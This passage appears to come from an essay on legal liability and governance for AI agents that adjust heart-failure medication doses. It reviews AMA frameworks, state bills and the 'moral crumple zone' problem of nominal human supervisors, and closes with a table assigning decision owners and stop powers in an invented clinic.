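The description of the New York bill comes from the Los Angeles Times piece, whose author opposes the bill. The Texas Medical Association's *AI Coverage Decisions Need Physician Review, New AMA Policies Assert* explains that Senate Bill 815 also lets the state's insurance department audit how health plans use algorithms. Texas thus requires human involvement before an automated system can refuse a patient payment, but the rules for automated changes of treatment are less direct.

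Some doctors want an explicit ban on AI replacing physicians in prescribing or managing care, and a resolution submitted to the AMA (2026) in March called for model state laws to impose one. It also sought to stop the Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the licensing authorities, from enabling independent licences for AI "providers". Refusing to license software makes sense for accountability, since a board can't question an agent's character or end its career as it can a doctor's. But that refusal doesn't settle whether a licensed organisation may delegate a narrow task to an agent.

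### The American Medical Association's framework

On 13 October 2026, the AMA published a non-binding framework for agents that perform clinical functions. Its central principle is that "clinical authority should be earned through evidence and maintained through demonstrated performance." *AMA releases governance framework for agentic AI in healthcare* (Vaidya, 2026) describes the framework as one of several attempts by industry groups to provide guidance in the absence of federal regulation.

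Kallur, in *American Medical Association Releases AI Governance Framework*, summarises its four questions, which apply readily to the invented injury:

| Question | What the organisation establishes | The hospital's answer |
|---|---|---|
| What clinical function does the AI perform? | The task, patients and setting | It raises spironolactone doses in outpatients with heart failure |
| What shows that it can do this, and what happens if it fails? | Performance, benefit, uncertainty and fit with the patients, with a stricter review where failure could do more harm | Tests at a 1% threshold; failure can stop the heart |
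| What may it do, and under what conditions? | The scope of its actions and the oversight they need | It may act alone below a 3% risk |
| Who is responsible for risks and outcomes? | Each party's authority, control, knowledge and ability to prevent harm | Nobody had written this down |

The second and third answers don't match because the hospital gave the agents more authority without any new evidence. The AMA recommends revisiting these two questions as monitoring results come in, and a hospital that did so would have noticed the gap.

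The fourth question is the most useful for lawyers because it focuses on who could have prevented the harm. By that standard, the hospital bears the largest share of responsibility in this case, followed by the two developers, and the prescribing clinician bears little or none. But the principle doesn't specify how to weigh knowledge against control when different parties had them. Here, the record vendor knew about the queue, while the hospital could have checked it every morning.

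The October framework also marks a change in emphasis by letting an agent's authority grow with the evidence. At its annual meeting in June, the AMA adopted policies that AI should be an assistive tool and not an autonomous decision-maker. In August, *The Physician's Role in the Digital and AI Era of Medicine* (2026) stressed that physicians had adapted to earlier technologies while keeping their profession's core responsibilities. A hospital could cite the October framework to support delegated dose changes, and an opponent could cite the June policies against them.

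### Supervisors in name only

A hospital could try to settle who is responsible by naming a clinician to supervise the agent. Suppose one cardiologist has two hours a week to sign for the 876 medicine changes that the supervisory agent releases, or about eight seconds for each. The cardiologist's name would be on the second patient's order, even though they couldn't realistically prevent the injury.

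Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist of technology, called this a "moral crumple zone" in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In Elish's account, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame when an automated system fails, even if the operator had little control, and this protects the system and its makers. *Agentic Safety and Guardrails*, a chapter on AI in academic medicine, makes the related criticism that "human-in-the-loop" has become a compliance phrase in health care.

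An often-cited example is a 2018 crash in Arizona, in which an Uber test car that was driving itself struck and killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg. Prosecutors did not charge Uber, but the safety driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment. Federal investigators found that the driver had been looking at a phone, but also criticised Uber's safety culture and its weak checks on drivers.

The case also shows the argument's limits, because the driver, whose whole job was to watch the road, could have braked. People sometimes have control and fail to use it, and a reviewer who releases a flagged order while the screen shows a potassium of 5.8 should be held responsible. Removing all personal responsibility could also give reviewers less reason to look carefully.

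Another reply is that patients need somebody to hold responsible, because if every party can blame another, an injured patient may spend years in court without compensation. A named supervisor at least gives the patient a starting point, but the hospital is a better one, since it has more money, more insurance and far more control than any one clinician. It could accept responsibility to the patient for the whole arrangement and then recover money from its suppliers.

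Doctors' organisations favour moving liability away from the person using the software. Jesse Ehrenfeld, speaking for the AMA, told TechNation that placing it solely on the end user "seems misguided", and pointed to the developer, vendor, implementer or purchaser instead. The AMA's House of Delegates went further on 9 November 2026, according to NewsBreak's *AMA Seeks Legal Protection for Doctors Who Reject AI Advice*. The AMA will seek laws that protect physicians who decline to use an AI tool or to follow its recommendation, and that make the vendor, manufacturer or distributor liable when a defective clinical product harms a patient.

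The first part would help reviewers disagree with an agent without fear, but it goes too far as a blanket rule, because a doctor who carelessly rejects a sound dose increase can also hurt a patient. Google's reviewers worsened more of g-AMIE's diagnoses than they improved, so human disagreement isn't always safer. Ordinary negligence law already protects a physician who had a reasonable ground for refusing. The second part suits the clinical agent that used an old result, but it barely addresses the hospital, because the threshold the hospital loosened wasn't a defect in anyone's product.

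A hospital can test whether the person named as supervisor is able to supervise by reviewing the worst error released last week and asking whether that person could have seen it, had time to judge it and had the power to stop it. If any answer is no, whoever designed the arrangement is responsible for that error.

### Who decides, with what evidence

The AMA advises health organisations to establish executive accountability before they introduce AI. In the invented clinic, one executive, such as the hospital's chief medical officer, should be accountable for the whole arrangement, and each decision has its own owner. Every owner can stop something without first asking the person whose budget or sales would suffer.

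| Decision | Owner | Evidence the owner must hold | Power to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which actions to delegate | Chief medical officer | Graded list of actions; results for each action from shadow mode | Withdraw any delegated action |
| Whether the law allows it | Hospital's chief lawyer | FDA documents covering live control; answers from state boards; suppliers' insurance | Block the launch in that state |
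| Whether a patient should use the agent | Patient's own clinician | The patient's consent; a list of their outside laboratories and doctors | Return the patient to ordinary care |
| How the clinical agent selects data and doses | Clinical agent's developer | Tests with old, missing and conflicting results | Withdraw a faulty version |
| Which thresholds customers may choose | Supervisory agent's developer | Sensitivity and false-alarm rate across the whole range on offer | Lock untested values |
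| Which threshold the clinic uses | Cardiologist who chairs the settings group | Written reason; test on past cases; forecast of missed errors | Restore the previous value |
| Whether test results reach the right record | Chief information officer, with the record vendor | Daily count of unmatched and missing results | Suspend medicine changes that depend on them |
| How many reviewers to employ | Chief operating officer | Reviewers' measured catch rate; number of flags waiting | Reduce the number of patients using the agent |
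| What happens to a flagged change | Reviewing clinician | The patient's results, the reason for the flag and what nobody has checked | Reject the change or halt all changes of that type |
| Whether to install an update | Clinic's technical lead | Test results for both agents; proof that the FDA's authorisation covers the change | Keep the old version, or require approval for every change |
| Whether the agents may keep running | Clinician overseeing the system | Weekly flags, audits of released changes and reports of harm | Stop the clinical agent at once |
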